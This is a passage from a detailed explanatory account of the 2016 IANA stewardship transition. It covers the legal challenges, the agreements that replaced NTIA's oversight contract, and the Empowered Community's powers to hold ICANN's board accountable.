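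The riders had more legal force, but they were temporary. The 2016 rider expressly ceased to apply in fiscal year 2017, which began on 1 October 2016, and ICANN's contract expired at the end of 30 September. NTIA could therefore wait for both to expire.

In June 2016 Cruz, two other Republican senators and a Republican congressman accused NTIA of having already broken the rider by spending money on the preparations, as CircleID's *GOP Lawmakers Say NTIA Violated Law in IANA Transition Plan* (2016) reported. The accusation depended on treating preparation for a handover as part of the handover. That reading is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Senate's appropriations committee had told NTIA to analyse any plan thoroughly and report on its progress every quarter.

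### Was the root zone government property?

Under the US constitution, only Congress can dispose of federal property. Opponents argued that the root zone file belonged to the United States and that NTIA was giving it away without permission. Their argument had some support in the IANA contracts, which had stated since 2003 that everything the contractor delivered became government property. In September 2015 the chairmen of the House and Senate judiciary committees, together with Cruz and Representative Darrell Issa, asked GAO for a legal opinion.

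GAO's *Department of Commerce--Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016) came out on 12 September, less than three weeks before the contract ended. GAO thought it unlikely that either the root zone file or the domain name system was US government property. It had found no government copyright or patent in either. Anyone could read the file, and nobody appeared to have a right to exclusive possession or use of the file or the system, a right that is central to ownership in common law.

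GAO did find some federal property, namely a service mark, printed reports that ICANN had submitted, and ten data cartridges with accompanying ring binders from 1998. NTIA was keeping all of it. The government also owned a right to ICANN's continued work until the contract ended. NTIA would have disposed of that right by cancelling the contract early, but not by letting it expire. GAO concluded that NTIA had the necessary authority even for an early cancellation.

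GAO acknowledged that this opinion had limits, because no court had decided the question and important contracts from the 1970s to the 1990s were missing. It also suspected that NTIA was understating the government's rights in data and software produced under the ICANN contracts. But any such rights would have survived the handover, so the uncertainty did little to help the opponents. GAO added that Congress could still act if it wanted direct US oversight to continue.

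### Foreign governments and free speech

Cruz and his allies warned that without US oversight, Russia, China and other authoritarian governments would gain power over what people could say online. Strickling replied that nobody had described a plausible way for this to happen. He also argued that the IANA contract was a poor tool for protecting speech, since it gave NTIA no authority over ICANN's daily operations.

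Strickling was right about the root zone. Even a government that controlled it could not have removed a newspaper's .com site without taking down every other .com site. A more realistic danger was that governments would persuade ICANN to write content restrictions into its agreements with the companies that run domains. NTIA did not approve those agreements. Its only real protection against such a change was the threat to move the IANA contract elsewhere, and the handover would remove that threat.

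Rosenzweig made a more careful case. He pointed out that ICANN's board could previously reject the GAC's advice by a simple majority but would now need 60 percent. Governments would also gain a say in the Empowered Community, the new association through which ICANN's constituent bodies could overrule the board. Strickling had a good answer to the first point, because the higher threshold applied only if no government had formally objected to the advice, and the United States could always object. He responded to the second by noting that governments could not use the new powers alone and had no say when the dispute concerned their own advice.

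But the United States had no veto over how the GAC would act within the Empowered Community, since a majority of governments could change the committee's rules. Rosenzweig was therefore right that governments gained formal influence, and Strickling went too far in assuring people that the plan did not expand their role relative to others. Still, governments gained a share in a collective power to restrain ICANN's board, not a power to censor websites. The opponents also did not mention the US government's part in the .xxx affair.

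### The case for a trial period

The handover would be difficult to undo, and nobody had used the new powers over ICANN's board. Rosenzweig called the handover "a leap in the dark" and proposed a two-year trial, during which NTIA would keep its oversight or at least be able to regain it. He could cite ICANN's board, which in 2015 had wanted the community to gain experience with the earlier accountability model before NTIA left.

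He also worried about two matters the plan had not fully settled. The first was whether ICANN, a California corporation, would stay in the United States. Members of the group working on jurisdiction after the handover were already arguing that they could consider moving it to another country. Strickling answered that ICANN's bylaws fixed its main office in Los Angeles County and that the board could not change this over the community's objection. The second was control of .gov and .mil, the domains of the US government and military. ICANN had promised in a letter not to transfer them without NTIA's written consent, but critics wanted a binding contract. No contract had protected the two domains before either, but NTIA's power to refuse changes had been a stronger safeguard than a letter.

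Strickling gave the main reply to the proposed trial, arguing that a delay would suggest the United States had never meant to leave and would strengthen the governments that wanted the UN to take over. As evidence of progress, he said that in Dubai in 2012, 89 countries had backed a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, and that almost 30 of them had since joined the GAC consensus to let the plan go forward. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a government can join a GAC consensus simply by not objecting.

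The trial faced a practical difficulty because, as Rosenzweig himself noted, ICANN had made its new bylaws conditional on the end of the contract. To hold the trial, ICANN would first have had to bring the bylaws into force separately. That was feasible, and board members had earlier said they would carry out the reforms even if politics delayed the handover. The argument for a trial was reasonable. Its opponents mostly answered that waiting would do harm, and they did not show that the new arrangement would work.

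The timing also mattered because the contract expired less than six weeks before a presidential election. Donald Trump, then a candidate, called the handover "stupid", according to Benton's *Make the internet American again?* Extending the contract by even one year would have left the decision to his administration.

### The lawsuit

On 28 September 2016, two days before the contract ended, Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued NTIA in a federal court in Galveston, Texas. They asked the judge to order an extension while the case went on. In the State of Arizona's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2016), the states repeated the property argument, which GAO had rejected about two weeks earlier, and said that NTIA lacked statutory authority to withdraw. They feared that ICANN might delete .gov, which they used for their websites, or charge more for it.

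The states' most inventive argument concerned free speech. They reasoned that a speaker on the internet would have almost no audience without an entry in the root zone, so an entry was in effect a licence to speak in a forum that the US government had created. They argued that NTIA would violate the First Amendment by leaving ICANN free to grant or refuse such licences. NTIA's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2016) responds that the amendment limits what the government may do to speech, and does not oblige it to keep control of a channel of communication. The government's lawyers added that the states had no part in the contract, had ignored two years of open discussion, and could name only harms that other parties might cause one day.

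Mozilla, the Internet Society and several industry associations supported the government in a joint *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2016). Judge George Hanks heard the case on the afternoon of 30 September and refused the states' request in a single sentence, as Next TV's *Judge Rejects AG Attempt to Block IANA Transition* (2016) reported. The contract expired that night.

Hanks gave his reasons a few days later. He found that the states had shown neither a substantial likelihood of winning nor a substantial threat of irreparable injury (Murphy, 2016, *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed*). In excerpts published by Domain Name Wire, a domain industry news site, he said that any past harm from ICANN had occurred under "the exact regulatory and oversight scheme" the states wanted to preserve. This counted strongly against the claim that NTIA had been protecting them.

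Hanks ruled only on whether to grant an emergency order, for which the states carried a heavy burden of proof. The states withdrew the suit two weeks later, according to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016), so he never reached a final judgment on the property and free speech claims.

### Why no act of Congress was needed

NTIA could end its role without Congress because it had taken on that role on its own, by signing the IANA contract under the Commerce Department's general powers to promote trade and coordinate telecommunications. The contract had an end date and an option to renew, and the government's lawyers argued in Galveston that if those terms were valid, so was a decision not to renew. To stop the handover, the states needed a law that required NTIA to renew, and they could not name one.

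According to the states, the agreement with Verisign ran until at least November 2018, so NTIA had to give up its role in approving root zone changes before the agreement expired. GAO found that NTIA's power to make contracts also allowed it to end contracts early in the public interest.

Congress had not written NTIA's role into law, so the executive could end it by letting it expire. Opponents had to pass new legislation to prevent this, and they failed to do so in time. If the role had been in statute, supporters would have needed majorities in both houses to repeal it, and the votes of 2014 suggest that they would have struggled in the House. Congress kept the power to legislate throughout, so the handover also depended on its inaction.

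### Attempts to reverse the handover

The Trump administration soon came under pressure to undo the handover. In 2017 Cruz held up the confirmation of David Redl, Trump's nominee to head NTIA. Redl had said at his hearing that it was "very difficult to put the genie back in the bottle", according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. That August he wrote to Cruz and Senator Mike Lee, promising to recommend a panel of experts to explore ways of "unwinding the transition". The Senate confirmed him in November. Domain Incite noted that he had promised only to recommend the panel to his superior, and wondered whether he was serious.

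In June 2018, NTIA asked the public whether the IANA Stewardship Transition should be "unwound" and, if so, why and how (*International Internet Policy Priorities*, 2018). The notice contained more than two dozen questions on internet policy, and in it NTIA described the privatisation of the system as one of its main initiatives and as complete. The Internet Governance Project said that Cruz had forced NTIA to ask about unwinding the transition. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replied that NTIA could not reverse the handover, and that trying would help authoritarian governments in debates over internet governance.

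NTIA ended its contract with ICANN by letting it expire, but restoring it would have required ICANN's signature or a new law compelling ICANN to accept oversight. By 2018 ICANN also had new bylaws and obligations to other organisations that were based on the US no longer having an approval role.

No one appears to have formally tried to reverse the handover, up to 2026. In October 2018, after several senior staff had left ICANN, Redl complained of an accountability deficit there and raised the question of restricting what its staff could do after leaving (NTIA, *Letter to ICANN Board Chair Chalaby on post-employment restrictions*, 2018). By then, NTIA no longer had a contract with ICANN.

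## What replaced the US government contract

On 1 October 2016, several agreements replaced NTIA's contract with ICANN. Each of the three IANA functions has its own agreement, and another covers editing the root zone. Largely the same people kept doing the work, but other organisations could now hold ICANN accountable for its performance and, in some cases, take the work away from it.

| Work | Customers | Main agreement | Who checks performance | How the operator can lose the work |
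|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | Five regional registries | Service agreement between the registries and ICANN | The registries, with advice from a review committee | Non-renewal, or termination after arbitration |
| Protocol parameters | The IETF | Memorandum of 2000 with ICANN, plus yearly supplements | The IETF | Cancellation with six months' notice |
| Names | Operators of top-level domains | Contract between ICANN and PTI | Customer Standing Committee and periodic function reviews | A separation process inside ICANN |
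| Editing the root zone file | ICANN | Agreement between ICANN and Verisign | ICANN | A tender for a successor |

### IP addresses

The five regional registries replaced NTIA as ICANN's contractual partner for this function. NTIA had paid ICANN nothing, but the registries reimburse it $650,000 a year under the *Service Level Agreement for the IANA Numbering Services* of their joint body, the Number Resource Organization (NRO).

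ICANN has two business days to acknowledge a request and, if it needs no further information, another four to update the records. If a valid request is still open after thirty business days, the registries may treat the delay as a failure to perform.

The easiest way for the registries to dismiss ICANN is to let the agreement run out. It renews automatically every five years unless one side gives twelve months' notice. To leave sooner, the registries must go through discussions and mediation, which can take 60 days each, and then persuade at least two of three arbitrators that ICANN has materially failed. ICANN gets 30 days to fix the failure, and the registries alone judge whether it has. They also choose the successor, and ICANN has to help with the move. ICANN has given up any rights in the published records, so it could not use them to obstruct a departure.

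The registries can use these powers only if they all agree. BTW Media, a trade news site, defends the rule, arguing that no region should have to accept a new operator because another region wants one. But the rule also gives each registry a veto, and a registry in serious difficulties might be unable to approve anything.

A review committee advises the registries on ICANN's performance but cannot start a dispute or end the agreement. Each region has two seats for community members and one for a member of its registry's staff. According to the NRO's *2025 IANA Numbering Services Review Committee Report* (2026), the registries made only two requests in 2025, one from Asia-Pacific and one from Latin America. Both were for autonomous system numbers, which identify whole networks, and ICANN handled both accurately and on time.

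ICANN missed one target in 2025, for reverse DNS, the system that looks up a name from an address. It met this target only 80 percent of the time. In June, updates took almost 43 minutes to spread by the agreement's measure, and the limit was ten. BTW Media found that half of that month's 130 updates took less than five minutes but the average was about twenty, so many of the others must have been very late. The committee still judged the year's performance acceptable and did not explain why the miss didn't matter more. It had invited public comments and received none.

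The address function has therefore worked well since 2016, but the test has been easy. ICANN has had only two requests a year, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would cope under pressure, and the registries have had no reason to test their power of dismissal. Both of Africa's community seats on the committee were also apparently empty, since its report lists only a staff member for that region.

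### Protocol parameters

The IETF needed the fewest new arrangements because it had had a direct agreement with ICANN since 2000. That agreement, published as Carpenter's *MoU Between IETF and ICANN concerning IANA* (2000), lets either side cancel with six months' notice without giving a reason.

Each year, the IETF and ICANN agree on a supplement to the memorandum that sets service levels, so the engineers can regularly ask for improvements long before they would think of leaving. They finalised the 2016 supplement in June, to take effect on the day of the handover. The IETF's contribution to the handover plan, which Lear edited, already describes the memorandum and its supplements as binding on the operator. The IETF did not ask for a new organisation to supervise ICANN, because NTIA had never been its main protection against a bad operator.

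### Why names were harder

The registries and the IETF could credibly threaten to leave because they existed independently of ICANN. They had their own members, income and ways of making policy, as well as agreements they could cancel. Most of the records they would have needed were public. The registries also ran large address databases, so they could probably have maintained the central one too.

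The names community was not independent of ICANN. Its supporting organisations were parts of ICANN, and the companies that ran generic domains were under contract to ICANN. This became awkward in 2016, when the three communities signed an agreement about the IANA trademarks. The number registries signed for themselves and the Internet Society signed for the IETF, but ICANN had to sign for the names community. Crépin-Leblond (2026), a former chair of ICANN's committee for individual users, recounts this in *IANA Intellectual Property*.

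To replace NTIA's power to move the names work to another organization, the drafters had to create an operator that could be separated from ICANN, people to oversee it, and a procedure for separating it.

### PTI and its supervisors

The operator is PTI, a California non-profit whose only member is ICANN. PTI carries out the names function under a contract with ICANN and does the address and protocol work as ICANN's subcontractor. ICANN is therefore contracting with an organization it controls. The contract is still useful because it puts the staff, duties and performance targets in one place, where others can inspect them and ICANN could transfer them to another operator if necessary.

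The Customer Standing Committee checks every month whether PTI has met its targets. Two members represent operators of generic domains, two represent operators of country domains, and other groups may send liaisons. If a problem persists, the committee can press PTI to correct it and can raise it with higher bodies within ICANN, but it cannot dismiss PTI.

The IANA Naming Function Review is broader and takes place about every five years. A team from across ICANN's constituencies considers whether PTI has kept to its contract and whether the contract still suits the customers. The first team reported favourably in 2021. The second began work in October 2023, and ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* (2025) found no deficiencies in PTI's performance. PTI had appeared to miss targets in some months, but in the cases the report describes, a customer's own systems caused the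 delay. No complaint about PTI had ever reached ICANN's ombuds, its independent complaints officer.

The team made four recommendations:

- Remove details of the policy on digital signatures from the contract, because they go out of date.
- Name the authority responsible for that policy in the contract instead.
- Publish the contract in its amended form.
- Count the five years between reviews from the end of the previous review, so that its effects have time to show.

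According to ICANN's page tracking the *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, the board approved all four on 14 September 2025. A planning group gave them the highest priority in January 2026.

These are minor repairs, which supports the finding that PTI works well. The third is still rather embarrassing for a system that relies on public scrutiny, because the reviewers had spent time on contract problems that amendments had already fixed. The team also skipped a comparison with the previous review period, which ICANN's bylaws call for, because it said none of the earlier recommendations could have affected the figures. That is a poor justification, since performance can change for other reasons. The good result comes from satisfied customers and insiders, and it is credible because operators of top-level domains would quickly notice if PTI mishandled their entries.

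### How names could leave ICANN

ICANN's bylaws contain a route by which the community could take the names function away from PTI, or PTI away from ICANN:

1. The Customer Standing Committee finds a serious problem and PTI fails to correct it. The committee refers the problem to the councils that represent generic and country domains.
2. If further attempts to solve it fail, both councils can start a special function review, for which each needs a supermajority.
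3. The review team investigates. It can recommend a working group on separation, which needs a supermajority in both councils again and the approval of ICANN's board.
4. The working group can recommend leaving things as they are, inviting other operators to bid for the work, or reorganising PTI or making it independent of ICANN.
5. The two councils and the board vote on that recommendation. If the board refuses, the Empowered Community may reject the refusal.

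No one has used this procedure. Even a change to the contract's wording needs a supermajority in both councils, according to a presentation by ICANN (2025). A separation would need several such votes in succession, and ICANN's board would take part in deciding whether ICANN should lose the work.

The drafters had a good reason to make separation difficult. Changing the operator carries risks for the whole internet, and a single faction should not be able to force it. But this makes the threat of separation weaker than the one NTIA held, since NTIA could put the contract out to tender on its own authority. The names community would need a failure so obvious that most of ICANN's constituencies agreed on it and kept agreeing through every stage, so a merely mediocre operator would probably keep its role.

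The contract also calls for a plan to move the work to a successor. The 2025 review team suggested publishing this plan along with the date it was last reviewed. An outsider considering a bid would want to read it.

### Verisign and the parallel run

In March 2015 NTIA asked ICANN and Verisign to propose a way of managing the root zone without NTIA. They built a version of their system that left out NTIA's authorisation, then ran it alongside the existing one for 90 days in 2016. The two systems produced identical root zone files throughout, as the test required.

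The parallel run was strong evidence that removing NTIA would not break the software or corrupt the root zone file. It could not show how ICANN and Verisign would behave if they had a dispute, or if a court or government put pressure on one of them.

ICANN and Verisign then signed the *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016). Domain Name Wire reported that Verisign and the Department of Commerce amended their older agreement to remove root zone management. Verisign now edits the root zone file for ICANN.

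The agreement runs for eight-year terms that renew automatically. ICANN can look for a successor if Verisign commits a serious breach and does not correct it within thirty days, or if it misses the same service target for the same reason three months in a row. From the fourth year, ICANN could also act on a recommendation from a consensus-based community process. Since the fifth anniversary, either side has been able to start a transition without giving a reason.

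Choosing a replacement for Verisign could easily take most of a year. ICANN would first set up a technical committee to draft a tender, then hold a public consultation of at least 40 days, invite bids and inspect the candidates. If no suitable bidder came forward, ICANN would have to prepare to edit the file itself for a time. A faster emergency plan exists in case Verisign stops working for more than a week.

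The first term ended in October 2024. *Verisign gets eight more years running the root* (Murphy, 2024) reported that the parties had renewed the agreement on 20 October, so the second term runs until 2032. On the same day they signed ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024), which requires both parties to keep plans for continuing the work after a disaster, review them every year and test them at least every other year. The amendment also gives priority to changes that fix minor faults in a top-level domain, and requires senior executives from both sides to meet at least twice a year. Most other terms stayed the same.

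The renewal suggests that neither ICANN nor Verisign was unhappy with the other. It is weaker evidence that Verisign was the best available operator, because an automatic renewal does not require ICANN to compare Verisign with other operators.

### A change to .br after the handover

If the operator of .br wanted to move Brazil's country domain to new servers today, the request would take much the same path as in 2014.

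1. The operator submits the new server details through ICANN's root zone management system.
2. PTI confirms that the request is genuine and tests whether the servers meet the published technical criteria.
3. PTI sends the change directly to Verisign.
4. Verisign may run technical checks of its own. If it finds a discrepancy, ICANN consults the operator in Brazil and decides whether to proceed. Verisign must then carry out ICANN's decision.
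5. Verisign edits the root zone file, signs it, publishes it and alerts the operators of the root servers.
6. Verisign confirms that it has made the change, and ICANN informs the operator.

Verisign no longer needs NTIA's authorisation before it acts, and NTIA no longer approves the keys that Verisign uses to sign the file. For Brazil, the symbolic gain is greatest when .br itself moves to a new operator, because the move no longer needs a US official's signature.

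The change also ended NTIA's advance check that ICANN had followed its own procedures, and no outside body does this now. Verisign cannot take over because it may question only the technical details. Instead, PTI publishes a monthly audit report that lists change requests and the policies that applied to them. Outsiders can use the report to discover a wrongful change, but only after it has taken effect. NTIA never used its check to refuse anything, so the practical loss has been small so far.

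### Who owns the name IANA

An operator needs the IANA name and the iana.org address as well as a contract and a copy of the records, because engineers look for the records under that name and at that address. Before the handover, ICANN owned the trademarks and the domain names, so it could have kept them if the registries or the IETF had hired another operator.

Lawyers for the names group compared ICANN, PTI and an independent trust as possible owners of the property. On 30 September 2016 ICANN assigned it to the IETF Trust, which already held the IETF's intellectual property. The trust licensed it back to ICANN, with a separate licence for each function so that one community could change its operator without disturbing the others. A Community Coordination Group, with three members each for names, numbers and protocols, advises the trust. According to Crépin-Leblond, the trust needs this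 group's approval to license a new operator or transfer the property.

The arrangement needed updating because the trust was due to be replaced. According to an IETF draft (2026), its successor, a Delaware non-profit called the IETF Intellectual Property Management Corporation, was founded in December 2022. In July 2024 the trust announced that it intended to transfer the IANA property to the corporation. Five agreements drafted in February 2026 would put the corporation in the trust's place, with the same obligations.

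Crépin-Leblond objected in April 2026. His most serious charge is that the trust appears to have already transferred the property without the group's authorisation, and that one person then signed a licence back to the trust for both sides. He also argues that a corporation can merge or dissolve in ways a trust cannot, and that nobody assessed the new owner as carefully as the lawyers had assessed the old one. He wants an independent investigation and new agreements.

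He presents these as concerns, not legal findings. The charge about the transfer is the hardest to judge. The 2026 agreements take effect only when the trust and the corporation sign a contract to transfer the trust's assets, which suggests at least part of the transfer was still to come. According to the agreements, the group had also consented. Crépin-Leblond replies that they do not show when it consented, or to what.

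Others were more willing to accept the change. In a December 2025 letter, *ALAC Position on the Proposed Amendment to IETF IPMC Bylaws*, ICANN's committee for individual users supported the transfer, provided that everyone involved agreed on the same text for the corporation's bylaws. After the corporation amended its bylaws, a member of the Community Coordination Group proposed in an email, *Amended IPMC Bylaws are in Effect*, that the group consent to the transfer, insist that the earlier agreements remained in force, and say it was unhappy with the process.

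The dispute has not affected the running of the root zone or the address pool. It matters because, according to Crépin-Leblond, the group never held a formal first meeting in ten years and so never adopted voting rules. The email gives this some support, since its author suggested working by correspondence because the nine members could not find a time to meet. A body that exists for a rare emergency can easily decay when no emergency comes, and so could the procedure for separating PTI from ICANN. The function review did not catch the problem. Commenters asked the 2025 team to look at the trademark agreements, but it considered them outside its remit.

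The IAB appoints the IETF's three members of the Community Coordination Group (CCG). Its *Call for Nominations for the Community Coordination Group (CCG)* (May 2026) still described the group as advising both the trust and the corporation.

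## How ICANN was made accountable without a government overseer

The new service agreements covered only ICANN's work on the IANA functions. ICANN also approves new domains, writes the contracts for the companies that run them and collects fees from those companies, and its board made the final decisions on all of this. Once NTIA could no longer threaten to move the IANA contract, nobody outside ICANN would have had much power over the board. California's courts and attorney general could still step in if ICANN broke state law, but the board could do a lot of harm without breaking it.

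At ICANN's London meeting in mid-2014, the groups that make up its organisation for generic domains issued their first joint statement. They wanted a way to hold the board to account after NTIA's departure, and Drazek and colleagues credit the statement with bringing about the working group on accountability. CircleID's *Proposal for Creation of Community Veto for Key ICANN Decisions* (2015) called the community "presently unempowered" and suggested changing the bylaws to let it recall directors and overturn board decisions on a short list of subjects. The final plan included both ideas. But the board could have ignored such rules unless somebody had the legal right to enforce them, so the drafters had to decide who would hold that right.

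### Members and designators

Under California law, a non-profit corporation can have members, who are similar to shareholders. Members elect the directors and can sue on the corporation's behalf or vote to dissolve it. Alternatively, the bylaws can name a designator, who appoints and can remove directors but has few other rights by law.

The working group's first draft, in May 2015, would have made ICANN's constituent bodies members in their own right. The second draft, that August, gave all the rights of membership to a single association, the "sole member", which could act only when enough of the constituent bodies agreed. The board opposed this model in September. California law does not let a corporation's bylaws take away all of its members' rights, so critics feared that the association might dissolve ICANN, whatever limits the drafters wrote. The board also complained that the association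 would gain a lot of power without the legal duties that directors owe to the corporation, and that the model was untested.

The group then made the association a designator instead. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the corporation has no members. The association, called the Empowered Community, appoints every director except the chief executive and can remove them.

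The community lost some rights under this compromise, and the drafters restored one of them in a weaker form. Each body in the association may inspect ICANN's accounts, as a member could, but ICANN can refuse if it believes the request serves the body's own commercial or political interests. More importantly, only the community's power over directors has a firm basis in California statute, while its other powers, such as rejecting a budget, are based only on the bylaws. To avoid disputes about dismissals, each new director signs a letter accepting that the Empowered Community may remove them at any time and for any reason. The letter also contains a resignation that takes effect as soon as the community removes them.

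### The five participants

The Empowered Community is a California non-profit association of five ICANN bodies, known as its decisional participants:

- The Address Supporting Organization (ASO), which represents the regional address registries.
- The Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), for operators of country domains.
- The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), for the companies that run and sell generic domains, other businesses and non-commercial users.
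- The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual internet users.
- The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC).

ICANN's committees of security specialists and root server operators chose to remain advisers.

The association has no staff or property, and its address is ICANN's own office. A delegate from each participant, usually its chair, sends notices and counts votes. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* stresses that these delegates only pass on their participants' decisions and are not "an independent upper chamber".

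The Empowered Community's power to appoint directors is mostly a formality, because it must appoint whoever the nominating bodies put forward. Its influence over the board comes mainly from its power to remove directors. The GAC nominates nobody, and government officials cannot serve as directors.

### Seven powers or nine

When NTIA approved the plan in June 2016, it counted seven community powers. They correspond to the list in ICANN's *Annex 02* (2016), part of the working group's draft from February of that year, together with the power over budgets:

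- Reject ICANN's budgets and its operating and strategic plans.
- Reject changes to the standard bylaws.
- Approve changes to the fundamental bylaws and articles of incorporation, and any sale of most of ICANN's assets.
- Remove an individual director.
- Recall the entire board.
- Start arbitration against ICANN, or ask the board to reconsider a decision.
- Challenge board decisions on reviews of the IANA functions, including any separation of PTI.

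A later ICANN leaflet lists nine powers, as do Drazek and colleagues. Both add the power to reject certain changes to PTI's governance, and the rights of inspection and investigation. The bylaws also list nine, but their ninth is the power to enforce the others, in court if necessary. They cover inspection and investigation elsewhere because the five participants do not exercise these rights as one body. A single participant can ask to inspect the accounts, and any three can require ICANN to hire an independent firm to investigate a credible allegation of fraud or gross mismanagement.

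The difference is therefore largely in how the powers are counted. Only the power over PTI's governance lets the Empowered Community, acting as a whole, reject a new kind of decision.

### How many must agree

An annex to the bylaws, Annex D, sets out how many of the five participants must agree before the Empowered Community can act.

| Action | Participants needed to start | Support needed to decide | Most objections allowed |
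|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws or articles, or a sale of most assets | None, as the board starts the process | 3 | 1 |
| Reject a budget, a plan, or a decision on PTI's governance or the IANA reviews | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Reject a change to the standard bylaws | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Remove a director nominated by the Nominating Committee | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Remove a director nominated by one of the participants | That participant | Three-quarters majority within that participant | Does not apply |
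| Recall the whole board | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Start arbitration against ICANN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| File a request for reconsideration | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The limit on objections has an effect only where the support of three of the five participants is enough, because the other two can then block the action by both objecting. If four support an action, only one is left to object, which is too few to block it.

Abstentions often matter more. A participant that misses the deadline counts as abstaining, so two participants can prevent a budget from being rejected by not responding.

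When a bylaw change comes out of a participant's own policy work, the Empowered Community also needs that participant's agreement to reject it. This prevents the other four participants from using the procedure to overturn, for example, a policy on country domains that the operators of those domains had agreed on.

### Rejecting a budget

Suppose the board approves a budget with a large rise in spending on conferences, and ICANN formally notifies the participants on 1 May. ICANN's financial year begins on 1 July.

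1. By 22 May, someone must petition one of the five participants, and that participant must accept the petition. The person can be an ordinary individual, if the participant's rules allow it. The complaint must concern a significant issue that somebody raised during the public consultation on the budget.
2. By 29 May, the participant must win the support of at least one other.
3. By 19 June, ICANN holds a public forum, where directors and the chief financial officer are expected to answer questions. If the petitioning bodies are satisfied, they can withdraw.
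4. By 10 July, each participant supports the petition, objects or abstains.

If the GNSO, the ccNSO and the ALAC support the petition while the ASO and the GAC abstain, the budget stands, even though nobody objected to the petition. If the ASO also supports the petition, the budget is void, even if the GAC objects.

The whole procedure can take 70 days, so in this example ICANN would start its financial year without an approved budget. It would use a caretaker budget, which the chief financial officer draws up from current operations. ICANN could keep paying its staff, rent and contractors but could not begin the disputed spending. The board would then have to consider the community's reasons when preparing a new budget, but would not have to follow them. The Empowered Community could reject that budget too, but could not write one.

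The IANA functions have a separate budget, which the board may not cut while it revises a rejected ICANN budget. A dispute over other ICANN spending, such as conferences, should therefore not affect the root zone.

### Removing the whole board

A recall removes fifteen of the board's sixteen voting directors, leaving only the chief executive. After receiving a petition, a participant has 21 days to accept it and another seven to win the support of two other participants. A public forum follows within 21 days, with at least one meeting in person, and the participants then have 21 days to decide. These limits again add up to 70 days, or longer if the forum waits for ICANN's next public meeting.

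Four participants must vote to recall the whole board. The GNSO, the ccNSO, the ALAC and the ASO can together recall it even if the GAC objects. If any one of them abstains, the recall fails unless the GAC supports it.

If the vote succeeds, the fifteen directors lose their seats as soon as ICANN's secretary receives the notice. The Empowered Community must name interim directors at the same time and replace them with regular ones within 120 days. The whole change from one regular board to the next could therefore take about 190 days. Interim directors must consult the community before making major decisions and hold a forum before replacing the chief executive, except in an emergency or where their legal duties require otherwise.

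Finding interim directors may be harder than winning the vote. The participants would have to agree on fifteen qualified people from all five of ICANN's world regions, with no more than five from any one region, and have them ready the day the old board leaves. The 70 days would be a short time for this, particularly for bodies that normally take months to choose one or two directors each.

### If the board refuses

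If the board has not complied with a decision within 30 days, any participant that supported it can call for mediation. ICANN pays the mediator, and either side can end the talks by declaring an impasse. To go to arbitration, the Empowered Community must then complete another round of petition, forum and decision, which takes up to 72 days and needs three supporters. The arbitrators should rule within six months of receiving the claim. If they find for the community, the board has another 30 days to comply, after which the community can ask a court to enforce the ruling.

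These stages take more than ten months in total, not counting mediation. By then, the period covered by a disputed budget would be nearly over.

In disputes about removing directors, the Empowered Community can sue immediately, because ICANN has agreed not to argue in court that the community should have tried arbitration first. This also strengthens its other powers, since a board that openly defied the community's rejection of a budget would give the participants a good reason to remove it.

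The community's power over the separation of PTI is weaker. The board can reject a recommendation to separate by a two-thirds vote, but it must then hold a forum and decide again. If it rejects the recommendation a second time, the community would have to pursue the matter through mediation and arbitration.

A request for reconsideration is an even weaker check. A committee of directors examines the complaint and advises the full board, which can uphold its original decision.

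### Fundamental bylaws

To keep the board from simply removing the new powers from the bylaws, the drafters divided the bylaws into standard and fundamental ones.

The board can change a standard bylaw with the votes of two-thirds of all directors, or eleven of sixteen. The change takes effect unless the Empowered Community rejects it, which requires the support of three of its five participants. This threshold is slightly easier to meet than the two-thirds community support required in an early draft that ICANN circulated on a mailing list.

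A change to a fundamental bylaw needs the votes of three-quarters of all directors, or twelve of sixteen, and then the approval of the Empowered Community. If too few participants reply, a fundamental change fails, but a standard change goes through. Approval has become fairly routine. In July 2026, for example, the ASO supported changes to the rules on IANA function reviews, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026).

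The fundamental bylaws include ICANN's mission, the rules on arbitration, the composition of the board, the budget procedure and the Empowered Community itself. They do not include the periodic reviews of ICANN's conduct or the main rules on government advice, which the board can change with eleven votes unless three participants stop it. The community cannot propose amendments to any bylaw, so it can protect the existing rules but depends on the board to improve them.

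### A limited mission

ICANN's bylaws confine it to coordinating names, numbers, protocol parameters and the root server system. They specifically bar it from regulating the services that use domain names, or the content those services carry, except where this mission expressly covers it.

This was the main answer to the fear that governments would persuade ICANN to add content restrictions to its contracts with domain companies. A company facing such a clause can now argue before arbitrators that ICANN has exceeded its mission.

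The protection has some gaps. Nobody can use the mission to challenge contracts that were in force on 1 October 2016, their renewals, or new contracts on much the same terms. ICANN may also negotiate and enforce "public interest commitments" that serve its mission. These are promises by domain companies about how they will run their domains. Arbitrators would have to decide whether a particular commitment concerned the stability of the domain name system or was a disguised restriction on content.

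### Binding arbitration

In the Independent Review Process (IRP), an arbitration panel decides whether ICANN broke its own articles of incorporation or bylaws. ICM Registry had used the process before the handover to challenge ICANN's rejection of .xxx, but that panel considered its findings advisory, and ICANN accepted them voluntarily in 2010.

The new bylaws make IRP decisions binding and enforceable in court. They also widen the panel's review, letting it examine the facts afresh and consider failures to act as well as decisions, including those of staff. In cases about the directors' duty to look after the corporation, however, the panel may not replace a reasonable business judgment with its own.

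Any person or organisation can bring a claim if ICANN's breach has directly harmed them, though the Empowered Community does not have to show harm. Each side chooses one arbitrator and these two choose a third, all from a standing panel of at least seven experts. ICANN's constituent bodies nominate the experts, and the board confirms them for five-year terms. If the standing panel has not yet been set up, the parties choose arbitrators from elsewhere. Earlier rulings guide later ones, and the losing side can appeal to the full standing panel within 60 days.

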